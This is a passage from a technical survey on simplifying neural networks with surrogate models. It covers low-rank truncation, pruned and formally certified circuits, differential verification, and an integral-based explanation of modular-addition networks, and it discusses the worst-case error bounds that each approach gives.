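Sinha and Fleuret also adjusted the compressed weights in each transformer block to match the original block's outputs on sample text. Plain truncation had given a perplexity of about 20,000, and the adjustment lowered it to 7.35. The adjusted weights are not a truncation of the originals, so the discarded singular values no longer determine the error. Finding it would require calculating the norm of W − W′ directly.

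Data-weighted truncation can substantially degrade a language model even when it changes only a small share of the parameters. *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (Khilar, 2026) used it to reduce the attention-output matrices, which hold about 7% of the model's parameters, from rank 2,048 to rank 512 in all 24 layers of Pythia 1.4B. Perplexity rose from 11.79 to 50.17, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, fell from 52.0% to 43.5%.

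The average error of the layers evidently doesn't determine perplexity on its own, since perplexity also depends on how later layers use the affected directions. Khilar concludes that the squared error in layer outputs is the right predictor of perplexity, but another data-weighted method in the comparison had a total squared error about 7% lower and a higher perplexity, 59.72.

Training can make low-rank surrogates more accurate. Andriianov and colleagues subtract approximately the same amount from each singular value, so small ones shrink proportionally faster, whereas ordinary weight decay multiplies them all by the same factor. For a 500-million-parameter model, this raised the achievable compression from 1.14 times to 1.89 times, with loss increasing by at most 4%. They chose the ranks using an entropy-based effective rank. Because this measure depends on the whole spectrum, a low value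 does not guarantee a small worst-case error.

### When inputs differ from the sample

Friedman and colleagues tested how simplified models behave on unfamiliar inputs. They collected the query and key vectors from 1,000 training sequences, used an SVD to find the strongest directions, and projected all queries and keys onto them. Projecting the queries is equivalent to replacing the query matrix with a low-rank one. The method is therefore a form of data-weighted truncation, except that queries and keys share the same directions.

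The bracket models learned from 200,000 sequences with 20 types of brackets, nested at most ten deep. The task was to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets. The networks seemed to solve it by computing the nesting depth in the first layer and using the second layer to find the most recent unmatched bracket at the same depth.

Keeping only four of the 32 dimensions was not enough on new structures, where the simplified models often attended to a position that was off by an even number. They kept the distinction between odd and even depths, which is prominent in the strongest directions, but lost finer information about depth.

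The original models' accuracy fell to about 75% when the nesting was deeper than in training. An eight-dimensional surrogate failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the networks may represent greater depths in directions that barely vary in the training data, so the SVD drops them. Replacing each query and key with the nearest of a small number of cluster centers led to similar failures.

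The surrogate that forces all attention onto the highest-scoring bracket needs no sample data, and it agreed closely with the original on new structures. On deeper nesting, the original often gave the correct bracket the most attention but also gave some to other brackets. The surrogate slightly outperformed the original there because removing this extra attention corrected some of the mistakes.

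#### From brackets to code

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original model predicted correctly. The simplified and original models consistently agreed more often on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go.

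The gap was largest when a model had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Reducing one head from 64 to 16 dimensions lowered agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. This head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps the model copy what came next. The gap was smaller for spaces and common keywords, which a model can often predict from nearby characters.

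Some changes in the inputs caused no clear gap. One was deeper nesting in Java functions, perhaps because other features of human-written code also help predict the brackets. In a task of translating instructions into commands, new combinations with the word "jump" caused no clear gap, and longer sequences caused only a small one.

Friedman and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on Lampinen and colleagues' 2024 study of learned feature representations. How strongly a network represents a feature depends partly on how common the feature is in training and how hard it is to compute, so a surrogate that keeps only the strongest directions may drop rare but necessary features. Including unfamiliar inputs in the sample can reduce this problem, but a rare feature may still account for so little variance that truncation removes it.

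Compression results for larger models show a similar pattern. Sinha and Fleuret used only Wikipedia text to compress LLaMA-7B and adjust its blocks. With 60% of the parameters left, perplexity was 1.5 times the original model's on other Wikipedia text, 2.6 times on web pages and 3 times on newspaper text. With 40% left, the factors were 2.4, 6.3 and 8.9. These are still averages over ordinary text, and individual passages may have much larger errors.

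### Bilinear layers in language models

For a bilinear layer, the discarded eigenvalues give the exact worst-case error of each output. Pearce and colleagues trained three language models with such layers, one with 33 million parameters on simple stories and two with 162 and 335 million parameters on web text. Further training can also make ordinary gated layers bilinear. In a test on the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama, gradually removing the activation function raised the loss by about 0.05 compared with the same amount of ordinary further training.

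For a layer in the middle of a language model, Pearce and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders as outputs in place of digit classes. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They approximated each output feature's activation with the largest eigenvectors of its interaction matrix. Over inputs where the feature was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with the true activation. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. Including inputs where the feature was inactive generally lowered the correlations.

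The results depend heavily on the autoencoder. For one layer of the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59. The autoencoder's reconstruction error barely changed, from 0.17 to 0.15. A low correlation may therefore mean that the output features were poorly chosen, not that the layer is hard to simplify.

#### A circuit for negation

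In the model trained on stories, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after a negation. An output feature activates when a word such as "not" occurs together with input features that predict negative words, and it makes positive words such as "good" more likely. Neither kind of input has much effect alone, so the circuit approximately multiplies them.

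The feature's interaction matrix has two unusually large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, as one would expect from multiplication, since x₁x₂ is a difference of two squares. A sentiment feature alone triggers both terms about equally, and they cancel. Adding a negation makes the positive term larger. The two-term surrogate's correlation with the true activation was 0.66 overall and 0.76 when the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example.

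#### What a correlation can miss

A surrogate can correlate perfectly with the true activation and still give wrong values, for example by always outputting half the activation. Large errors on rare inputs also have little effect on the correlation. Suppose a feature's activation has a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate is exact except on one input in a million, where it is off by 100. If these errors are unrelated to the activation, the correlation is still about 0.995. Pearce and colleagues measured much lower correlations. At 0.75, even the best rescaling of the surrogate leaves 44% of the variance in the activation unexplained.

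A worst-case bound for the negation circuit depends on its third-largest eigenvalue in magnitude. Typical interactions between different input features have a standard deviation of 0.004. A random symmetric matrix with entries of this size and the model's 512 dimensions would have eigenvalues up to about 0.18 in magnitude. If the discarded eigenvalues are similar, the surrogate's error on inputs of length R could reach 0.18R², more than a quarter of the positive term's maximum of 0.62R².

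## Pruned subnetworks of image classifiers

Truncating a matrix keeps all of a network's neurons and simplifies how they combine. Pruning instead removes some weights, neurons or filters (small grids of weights that an image network slides across a picture) and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers isolate a circuit, the subnetwork they think drives a behavior, by holding all other components at constant values, a method they call patching. Zero patching sets every constant to 0, and mean patching sets each one to its component's average over some training inputs.

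Holding a neuron at a constant c has the same effect as deleting it and adding c times its outgoing weights to the next layer's biases. A circuit is therefore a smaller network with the same inputs and kind of output as the original, which makes it a surrogate. The choice of constant affects the error. If a neuron's value always lies between 4 and 6 and its outgoing weights form a vector of length 1, patching with 0 can change the input to the next layer by as much as 6, while patching with 5 changes it by at most 1.

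### Many small weights

Let D be the matrix of weights that pruning deletes from a layer, with zeros where it keeps weights. For inputs of length at most R, the worst-case error before the nonlinearity is ‖D‖ · R, as with a truncated matrix.

The most common pruning rule deletes the weights closest to zero. But ‖D‖ can be large even if every entry of D is tiny. For example, a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs might have a weight matrix with 0.5 everywhere on the diagonal and 0.01 everywhere else. Pruning keeps the 100 diagonal weights and deletes the other 9,900, which are each 50 times smaller.

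Now let every input be 0.1, so the input vector has length 1. Each output is 0.05 + 99 · 0.01 · 0.1 = 0.149 in the original layer and 0.05 in the pruned layer. Pruning removes about two thirds of the output, and the error vector has length 0.99, which equals ‖D‖. On an input with a single 1 and 99 zeros, the error is only about 0.1. If the deleted weights had random signs, ‖D‖ would be about 0.2, because their contributions would mostly cancel. A pruning rule that scores each weight separately can't distinguish these cases.

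### Two guarantees from pruning theory

Baykal, Liebenwein and colleagues at MIT developed sensitivity-based sampling around 2019. For each weight, their method estimates the largest share it contributes to its neuron's sum across a small sample of inputs. It then picks weights at random, favoring those with large shares, and scales up the ones it picks so that the sum stays correct on average. The resulting bound on the outputs' relative error holds only with high probability for an input drawn from the data distribution, so individual inputs may have much larger errors.

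Other results concern networks with random, untrained weights. Pensia, Rajput and colleagues proved in 2020 that a random network about twice as deep as a target network, and somewhat wider, very probably contains a subnetwork that approximates the target. The proof approximates each target weight by the sum of a subset of n random numbers. There are 2ⁿ subsets, so if n is a modest multiple of log(1/ε), at least one sum is very likely to be within ε of the target weight. The probability concerns only the draw of the random weights, and if the draw succeeds, the error bound holds for every input in a ball. However, the theorem only proves that a subnetwork matching a known target exists, and it provides no error bound for a circuit cut out of a trained network.

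### Circuits with a guarantee over a region

Hadad and colleagues certify such circuits with a verifier instead of norms. They define two kinds of guarantee over the set of images whose pixels each differ from those of an original image by at most a chosen radius.

A circuit is input-robust if, with the patching constants fixed, its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every image in the region. It is patching-robust if, with the image fixed, its output stays within δ of the full network's output for every combination of values that the deleted components would take in the full network on some image in the region. Patching robustness resembles the pessimal ablation in Gross and colleagues' proofs, but it allows only values that the network can produce.

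Most verifiers accept only one network, so the researchers stack the full network and the circuit into one. For input robustness, both halves receive the same image. A digit classifier and its circuit become a network with 20 outputs, the first ten from the full network and the last ten from the circuit. For an image of a 3, the verifier must prove that the two logits for 3 never differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the full network receives the varying image and passes its values for the deleted components to the circuit, which receives the original image.

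The verifier, α,β-CROWN, encloses the possible outputs between linear bounds. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, for example by treating a ReLU as active in one case and inactive in the other. It could spend up to 45 seconds per query on this splitting.

A greedy search finds the circuit. It starts with the full network and goes through the components from the last layer to the first. It removes a component if the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit still meets the tolerance.

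This search can stop too early. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for inputs between 0 and 1, using three neurons. Deleting any one of them changes the output, so the search keeps all three, although deleting the first two together would leave the output unchanged. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components never makes a good circuit bad. They can guarantee that condition by requiring both kinds of robustness at once, with a patching region that contains the input region, but they also have to assume that any mixture of neuron values from different images in the region could come from a single image. This assumption is strong because neurons that depend on the same pixels usually can't vary independently.

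#### Certified and sampled circuits

For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same greedy search but checked the tolerance only on a batch of unaltered images. They then used the verifier to test whether the circuits it found were input-robust. The table gives averages over about 100 circuits per task. TaxiNet is a regression task in which a network uses runway images to help steer a taxiing aircraft.

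| Task | Full network | Sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that were robust | Certified circuit | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

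The certified circuits were robust in 100% of cases on all four tasks, which was inevitable because the search made only removals that the verifier had approved. On MNIST, four out of five sampled circuits, which had matched the network on the sample, exceeded the tolerance somewhere within a radius of 0.01, or about 2.5 of 255 gray levels per pixel. Finding a sampled circuit took less than half a second. The experiment did not include a sampled search that also tried altered images, which would take longer but would probably catch some of these failures.

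The certified and sampled circuits overlap a lot. On MNIST, an average of 4.1 neurons appeared only in the certified circuit, and 0.8 appeared only in the sampled one.

#### Radius and tolerance

The certified circuits are no longer much simpler than the network when the region grows. At a radius of 0.05 on MNIST, they kept 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits were robust. On TaxiNet, they kept 7.9 of the 8 filters when the radius doubled from 0.005 to 0.01. Some of these components may be unnecessary, since the search has to keep a component whenever the verifier runs out of time.

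The meaning of a certificate also depends on the tolerance, which the user sets. Hadad and colleagues chose 2.0 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5.0 for GTSRB. For TaxiNet they chose 0.92, the network's root-mean-square error. On the classification tasks, the tolerance applies only to the logit of the correct class. The other logits can change by any amount, so the certificate doesn't guarantee that the circuit and the network predict the same class.

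They tried two stricter or more relevant criteria on MNIST. When all ten logits had to stay within 4.0 of their original values, only 6% of sampled circuits were robust, and the certified circuits needed 28.1 neurons. Even this criterion would guarantee the same predicted class only when the original margin was above 8. The other criterion required the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, and certified circuits then needed only 12.0 neurons.

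#### Varying the patched values

Circuits found with ordinary patching also often failed when the patched values varied. On MNIST, 58.0% of circuits from zero patching and 55.7% from mean patching were patching-robust. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 46.4% and 33.3%. The certified CIFAR-10 circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters at a tolerance of 0.1, so they hardly simplified the network.

On MNIST, however, the certified circuits were smaller than the others, with 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zero patching. This is probably because a neuron's values on nearby images are closer to its value on the original image than zero is. With a radius of zero, every deleted component would keep its original value, and even an empty circuit would pass. In an experiment that required both kinds of robustness, one search did end with an empty circuit. A patching-robust circuit may therefore be small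 only because the region was small.

### Tracking the difference between two networks

Multiplying spectral norms is a cheap way to bound a pruned network's error, but the product assumes that the error points in the worst direction at every layer. Take a network with two inputs x and y between −1 and 1 and three hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 0.1y + 2)
h₂ = ReLU(−x + 0.1y + 3)
h₃ = ReLU(x + y − 5)

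The output is h₁ − h₂ + 10h₃, and pruning deletes the three weights on y. The spectral norm is 1.01 for the deleted weights and 10.1 for the output weights, and an input can have length up to √2. Multiplying these three numbers gives a bound of about 14.4.

The actual error is zero because both networks compute 2x − 1 on this domain. h₁ and h₂ are always positive here, so deleting their weights on y changes each by 0.1y, and these changes cancel in the output. The third neuron is zero with or without its weight on y.

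Differential verification finds such cancellations by following the difference between two networks layer by layer. Let h be the original network's values after some layer, and e the difference between the two networks there. If the next layer has weights W in the original and W′ in the pruned network, and their biases are equal, the difference before the next nonlinearity is

(W − W′)h + W′e.

The first term is new error from the deleted weights, and the second is earlier error passing through the layer. The verifier keeps both as functions of the input, so errors that depend on the same pixel can cancel. At each ReLU, it uses the range of possible values to determine whether the neuron is always active or always inactive. If the neuron is always active in both networks, the difference passes through unchanged, and if it is always inactive in both, the difference becomes zero. The verifier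 usually needs to approximate only where a neuron may switch between the two states.

#### Two copies of the same network

Analyzing two networks separately can produce a large bound on the difference between their outputs, even if the networks are identical. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* with a small network whose output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where both inputs are between 0 and 1. The second ReLU's input can be positive or negative, so their analysis replaces that ReLU with a linear function plus an unknown error of up to 0.5 in either direction. If two copies of the network each get their own unknown error, the computed bounds on the difference between their outputs are −1 and 1. Tracking the difference directly gives 0, because the difference starts at 0 and no layer adds to it.

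*ReluDiff* (2020), an early method for differential verification, reports that leading single-network verifiers had this problem and struggled to prove that two identical networks were the same. Stacking a network and its circuit, as Hadad and colleagues do, encodes their shared input, but a general verifier still approximates the ReLUs in the two halves separately.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* measures how much it helps to track the difference between the original and pruned networks. On pruned MNIST networks, its program certified about 15 times as many error bounds when it tracked the difference as when it analyzed the two networks separately. With tracking, it certified 352 bounds in total, compared with 175 for α,β-CROWN, although α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples. Tracking the difference may help less when pruning changes the weights a lot.

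Tracking the difference between two networks did not help prove that they always choose the same class, and it slowed the verifier down. Even a small difference can change the chosen class when the top two are nearly tied. The method did help when the proof covered only inputs on which the original network was confident. If the original gives one class a probability of at least 90%, that class's logit exceeds every other by at least ln 9, or about 2.2, so the pruned network can choose another class only if its logits differ enough to close this gap. On pruned networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, the method proved 77 such claims, and α,β-CROWN proved 18. The input domains were boxes measured in standard deviations of the data, so these proofs did not depend on chosen examples.

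#### Recent results

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) applied differential verification to CIFAR-10 networks with five layers of 2,048 neurons. Differential methods usually need two networks of the same shape, so *SimCert* kept each deleted neuron as a placeholder with value zero. It then calculated how far 30 randomly chosen pixels could change before the outputs of the original and pruned networks might differ by more than a tolerance. The worst-case radii come from *NeuroDiff* (2020), a successor to ReluDiff. The last column gives the radius within which at least 99.99% of inputs meet the tolerance.

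| Pruned | Tolerance | Radius for every input | Radius for 99.99% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.439 |

Requiring the guarantee to hold for every input reduces the radius by only 8% to 17%. These regions are also much larger than those of Hadad and colleagues, but they allow only a few pixels to change. Pruning removes at most 15% of the networks' neurons, and it would have to remove far more to leave a circuit that someone can understand. The 99.99% also refers to pixel values drawn independently at random, which real images don't resemble.

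Other researchers are extending the method beyond pruning. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) uses it to certify surrogates that replace activation functions with polynomials. Athavale and colleagues compare one network's outputs on two nearby inputs, anywhere in the input space. Their program handled layers of up to 500 ReLUs, while earlier programs for this task reached about 15 ReLUs in total. Language models are far larger than any of these networks.

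### Transformer circuits over a fixed list of prompts

For transformers, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* uses a finite set of inputs instead of a region around an image. It studies a model with about 8,000 parameters on two tasks, choosing the right closing quotation mark and choosing the right closing bracket. Each task has 128 possible inputs. For each task, a solver proved that a small circuit makes the same choice as a simple program on all 128 inputs, that every connection in the circuit matters for at least one input, and that irrelevant changes to the text don't affect the choice.

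At the scale of GPT-2 Small, pruning alone didn't produce an exact small circuit. One bracket circuit was right on all 512 prompts used to select it but failed on one of 256 new prompts. A later circuit was right on all 512 new prompts, but it included all 144 attention heads. A quotation-mark circuit with 17 connections failed on one of 512 new prompts.

The paper therefore changes the model by removing layer normalization, replacing the attention pattern of selected heads with short programs, and adjusting only the weights that carry these heads' results. The final circuit has three connections, which lead from the token embeddings through the first feedforward layer and one program-controlled head to the output. Its declared domain is a list of 1,280 prompts, and it chooses correctly between a single and a double quotation mark on all of them. The claim does not cover the other tokens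 in the vocabulary, and the solver found that the circuit fails on an input outside the list.

Running the circuit on 1,280 prompts would be enough to check its choices, but the solver also covers a continuous set of changes to the vector that the circuit passes to the output. Since the output step is linear, the largest safe change per entry is exactly the difference between the two quotation marks' scores, divided by the sum of the absolute differences between their output weights. The smallest value of this limit over the prompts is 0.015.

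The proof applies to the modified model, and even in that model the circuit is not the only mechanism for the task. With both of the originally selected attention heads removed, the full model still chooses the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, using components outside the circuit.

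## A modular-addition layer replaced by an integral

Pruning simplifies a layer by deleting neurons, but when the neurons follow a regular pattern, one formula can replace them all. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) replaces a layer of 512 ReLU neurons with an integral and bounds the main part of the resulting error for every possible input.

Their network, a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, adds two whole numbers modulo 59. Counting starts again from 0 after 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11. The researchers fixed the attention weights at ½, so the heads just mix the two numbers' vectors equally. The result passes through the ReLU layer, and a matrix turns the neurons' values into 59 logits, one for each possible answer. After training on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs, the network answers all of them correctly.

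### Frequencies and phases

The network represents numbers as angles. At frequency 12, for example, adding 1 to a number turns its angle by 12/59 of a full circle. Adding two numbers adds their angles, and 59 steps make a whole number of turns, so the angles start again at 59. The number a has the angle ka, where k, the angle for one step, is 2π/59 times the frequency. The network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

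Nearly every neuron works mainly with one frequency, k. The input it gets from a number a is close to a multiple of cos(ka + φ), where φ is the input phase. Its output weight for the answer c is close to a multiple of cos(kc + ψ), where ψ is the output phase. The integral is possible because ψ is almost exactly 2φ and the phases of neurons with the same frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

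Averaging the waves for the two inputs gives

½cos(ka + φ) + ½cos(kb + φ) = cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ).

The factor cos(k(a − b)/2) is the same for all neurons with this frequency, so it only scales their joint contribution. Its sign makes no difference, because reversing it has the same effect as adding π to every φ, which adds a full turn to 2φ.

### From a sum to an area

Leaving out the common factor, the neurons with one frequency contribute

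Σ wᵢ · ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] · cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

to the logit for c, where wᵢ is the strength of neuron i. Now sort the neurons by phase and draw a rectangle for each one. Its width is wᵢ, rescaled so that all widths add up to 2π, and its height is the rest of the term. Side by side, the rectangles approximate the area under a curve, as in the rectangle rule from calculus. The exact area is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)cos(k(a + b − c)),

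with φ running from −π to π.

This follows from substituting θ = φ + k(a + b)/2, which turns the ReLU factor into ReLU(cos θ) and the other factor into cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)). Without the doubled phase, the substitution would produce (a + b)/2 instead of a + b. Expanding the cosine gives a cos 2θ term and a sin 2θ term. The sine term integrates to zero by symmetry, and the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2 is 2/3.

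Putting the common factor back gives the surrogate for the logits,

logit(a, b, c) ≈ Σ Zₖ · |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)),

with one term per frequency and a constant strength Zₖ for each. Every cos(k(a + b − c)) reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. The other factor can nearly wipe out a frequency. If the inputs differ by 27, it is 0.03 for frequency 12, but it is still 0.98 for frequency 22, so the network needs several frequencies.

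Zhong and colleagues had already found this formula in 2023 by running the ReLU layer on every input, and they named it the "pizza" algorithm. The integral explains how the layer computes the formula.

### Bounding the remainder

Let h be the curve, and let neuron i's rectangle cover the interval from vᵢ₋₁ to vᵢ. The rectangle has the height h(φᵢ) everywhere, while the curve has the height h(x). If the slope of h never exceeds 2, these heights differ by at most 2|x − φᵢ|, so

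remainder ≤ 2 · Σ ∫ |x − φᵢ| dx,

where each integral runs over one rectangle. A rectangle of width 0.05 with its phase in the middle adds 0.00125 to the bound. It adds more if the phase is off center or outside the rectangle. Since the output phases are not exactly 2φᵢ, Yip and colleagues also add the sum of wᵢ|ψᵢ − 2φᵢ|.

The slope limit of 2 holds for all a, b and c, so one pass through the neurons' widths and phases covers every input. The computation grows linearly with the number of neurons. Running the layer on all 3,481 pairs instead takes about 228 million multiplications for each of its two weight matrices. Yip and colleagues, following Gross and colleagues, use this reduction in computation as a measure of understanding. The reduction has little practical value at this size because the sum is easy to evaluate for each of the 59 values of a + b.

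#### Two halves of a ReLU

Splitting ReLU(x) into x/2 + |x|/2 and treating the halves separately improves the bound. For a neuron with a single frequency, the linear half integrates to zero, so its error can't be measured relative to the size of the integral. But this half needs no integral, because its contribution to the logits is a term that depends on a plus a term that depends on b, and a 59 × 59 table stores these terms exactly.

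The quadrature bound then has to cover only the absolute-value part. This part repeats every half turn, so the researchers can fold all the neurons into an interval of length π, which makes the rectangles half as wide.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that the absolute-value part of the ReLU is mainly responsible for the addition. They trained a similar network with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23 and found the same doubled phases. Replacing the ReLU with |x| after training left accuracy at 100%, while replacing it with x reduced accuracy to 4%, about chance.

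### How large the bounds are

The errors in the table are relative to the average magnitude of the exact integral. For |x|, the integral is (4/3)cos(k(a + b − c)), with an average magnitude of 0.85. The actual errors are the largest that Yip and colleagues found when they evaluated the sum for all inputs.

| Frequency | Actual error | Bound | Bound without splitting the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.3 |
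| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.9 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.8 |

Yip and colleagues call a bound non-vacuous if it is below 1. A surrogate that always outputs zero has an average error of 1 on this scale and a worst-case error of 1.57. A bound of 0.70 therefore proves that, on every input, the integral captures a substantial part of what these neurons compute.

The four error bounds do not prove that the network answers correctly. Suppose that all four frequencies are equally strong and that a = b, so no frequency is weakened. In the surrogate, the logit for the right answer is then about 3.0 higher than the logit for the number three above it. The bounds together allow an error of about 3.7 in this gap, so the margin rule cannot guarantee that the right answer has the higher logit in the network. The actual errors would change the gap by less than 0.3. Bounding the gap directly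 would help, because the same neurons produce the errors in both logits.

The bound also leaves out parts of the network, including the biases and the connection that bypasses the ReLU layer. It ignores a weaker second frequency in most neurons, usually twice the main frequency. The surrogate explains 99% of the variation in the logits that comes from the absolute-value half, but only 86% of the variation in the full logits. Dropping the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)| raises the 86% to 98%.

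The second frequency accounts for this difference. Through the linear half, it adds a term proportional to −cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c)). This term favors the right answer when |cos(k(a − b)/2)| is close to zero, which is where the surrogate predicts a small margin. The integral omits this term, although the table for the linear half includes it.

### Why the bound is ten times too large

The bounds are 11 to 16 times the actual errors, partly because the slope argument does not account for cancellation. If the curve is a straight line across a rectangle with its phase in the middle, the area missing on one side equals the excess on the other. The error is then zero, but the bound counts both areas as error.

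This can't be the whole explanation, because 128 neurons with equal weights and evenly spaced phases would have a relative bound of only about 0.09. The trained network has uneven weights and phase gaps, so laying the rectangles side by side shifts many of them away from their own phases, and the bound grows with that distance.

Yip and colleagues would prefer to center each rectangle on its phase, which leaves gaps in some places and overlaps in others. A gap next to an overlap causes little error, because the missing area and the extra area partly cancel. But they don't know how to calculate this effect efficiently, and their attempts gave bounds that were too crude. They conclude that they do not completely understand the numerical integration. They identify the integral that the neurons approximate, but not why these phases and weights approximate it so well. Gross and colleagues had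 a similar problem when they multiplied the small remainders of four matrices.

### The same pattern in other networks

Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 150 more networks, for a total of 151. In 100 of them, every neuron not dominated by a constant had the same main frequency in its input and output. The phases matched the doubling rule closely at all main frequencies in 78 of these 100, and were roughly evenly spaced in 54.

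The 100 networks had 358 clusters of neurons, one for each frequency in each network. In 295 clusters, the actual errors were all below 0.1. The median integration bound for these was 0.40, less than half of the integral's average magnitude of 0.85, and 99% of the bounds were below 0.85. This shows that the proof method works when a network approximates the integral well. The researchers excluded the 51 networks with mismatched frequencies from this calculation, so it doesn't show whether the method works for them.

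Later theory makes the pattern less surprising. He and colleagues show that the difference between ψ and 2φ shrinks steadily to zero in a simplified model of early training with x² as the activation function. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows, if each neuron has an independent random phase for each of the two inputs and an output phase equal to their sum. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a ReLU network with embedding weights that resemble the pizza algorithm. These results concern idealized or constructed weights, so they do not give a tighter bound for a trained network.

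### Permutations instead of numbers

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements that allows every step to be undone, and so is combining permutations. The networks that Wu and colleagues studied for this task have a structure much like the integral, but with an exact sum instead.

In Wu and colleagues' idealized network, each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from a small set, and every permutation rearranges the set. For permutations of five objects, the simplest useful set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which gives 25 pairs. Changing the inputs, and the answer along with them, therefore only reorders the terms of the sum. The shift from φ to θ leaves the integral unchanged for the same reason, but it moves a finite set of phases to new places on the curve. Yip and colleagues therefore have to bound an integration error, whereas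 Wu and colleagues only have to bound the difference between the idealized and trained weights.

Their result is also a stronger kind of claim, because it bounds the accuracy of the whole network. The guaranteed accuracy averaged 91.7% over the 55 of their 100 networks that fit the explanation. The method also gave informative bounds for some networks trained on permutations of four objects or on the 60 even permutations of five. But 48% of the networks trained on the first group and 78% of those trained on the second did not fit the explanation. Wu and colleagues speculate that networks without all the required neurons approximate the sum by an integral, as in modular addition.

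Wu and colleagues also used networks that add modulo 53 to examine the evidence for an earlier explanation of the permutation networks. That explanation requires nontrivial subgroups, which addition modulo a prime doesn't have. Yet when they repeated the intervention tests that had seemed to support it, the addition networks responded in the same direction as the permutation networks. For example, replacing the ReLU with |x| improved the performance of both. The tests therefore can't be used to determine whether the explanation is right.

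Wu and colleagues had less success bounding the loss than the accuracy. A prediction is guaranteed to be correct if its margin exceeds the error bound by any amount, but guaranteeing a low loss requires a large excess. With 120 possible answers and an excess of 0.1, the bound guarantees only a loss of at most 4.69, barely better than the 4.79 from guessing.

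## A quadratic in place of a ReLU layer

Yip and colleagues could replace a ReLU layer with an integral because its neurons followed a regular pattern. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, replace a layer with a polynomial, which doesn't require such a pattern. They calculate the polynomial from the layer's weights and a few statistics of its inputs, without running the network. If the polynomial is quadratic, researchers can inspect its eigenvectors, as they can with a bilinear layer. But the method minimizes an average error, so a worst-case bound requires a separate argument.

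### Fitting a polynomial to the weights

Take a layer f(x) = Uφ(Wx + b), where U contains the output weights and φ is the ReLU. The best linear surrogate Bx + a minimizes the mean squared error, and ordinary least squares gives

B = Cov(f(x), x) · Cov(x)⁻¹.

One would normally estimate the first covariance by running the layer on many samples. If the inputs are Gaussian, Stein's lemma gives it directly. Let yᵢ be the pre-activation of neuron i, the number that enters its ReLU. Then

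Cov(φ(yᵢ), xⱼ) = Cov(yᵢ, xⱼ) · E[φ′(yᵢ)].

The slope φ′ of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't, so its expected value is the probability that the neuron is active. The covariance of the inputs then cancels, and B = UPW, where P is a diagonal matrix of these probabilities. The best linear surrogate multiplies each pre-activation by the neuron's probability of being active instead of applying the ReLU, and a constant term corrects the mean.

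To fit a quadratic, Belrose and Rigg add every product xⱼxₖ as an extra input and solve the least-squares problem again. This requires the mean of φ(yᵢ)xⱼxₖ. They split xⱼ and xₖ each into a part that depends linearly on yᵢ and a remainder independent of it, which leaves only integrals over yᵢ alone.

For a single Gaussian, the resulting surrogate is simple: each ReLU becomes the best quadratic for that neuron's own pre-activation. If y has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this is

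ReLU(y) ≈ 0.20 + 0.50y + 0.20y².

These are the first terms of the Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials that are uncorrelated when their input is Gaussian. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that stopping the series at any degree gives the best polynomial of that degree in mean squared error. For this neuron, the best linear function explains 73.3% of the output variance and the best quadratic explains 96.7%.

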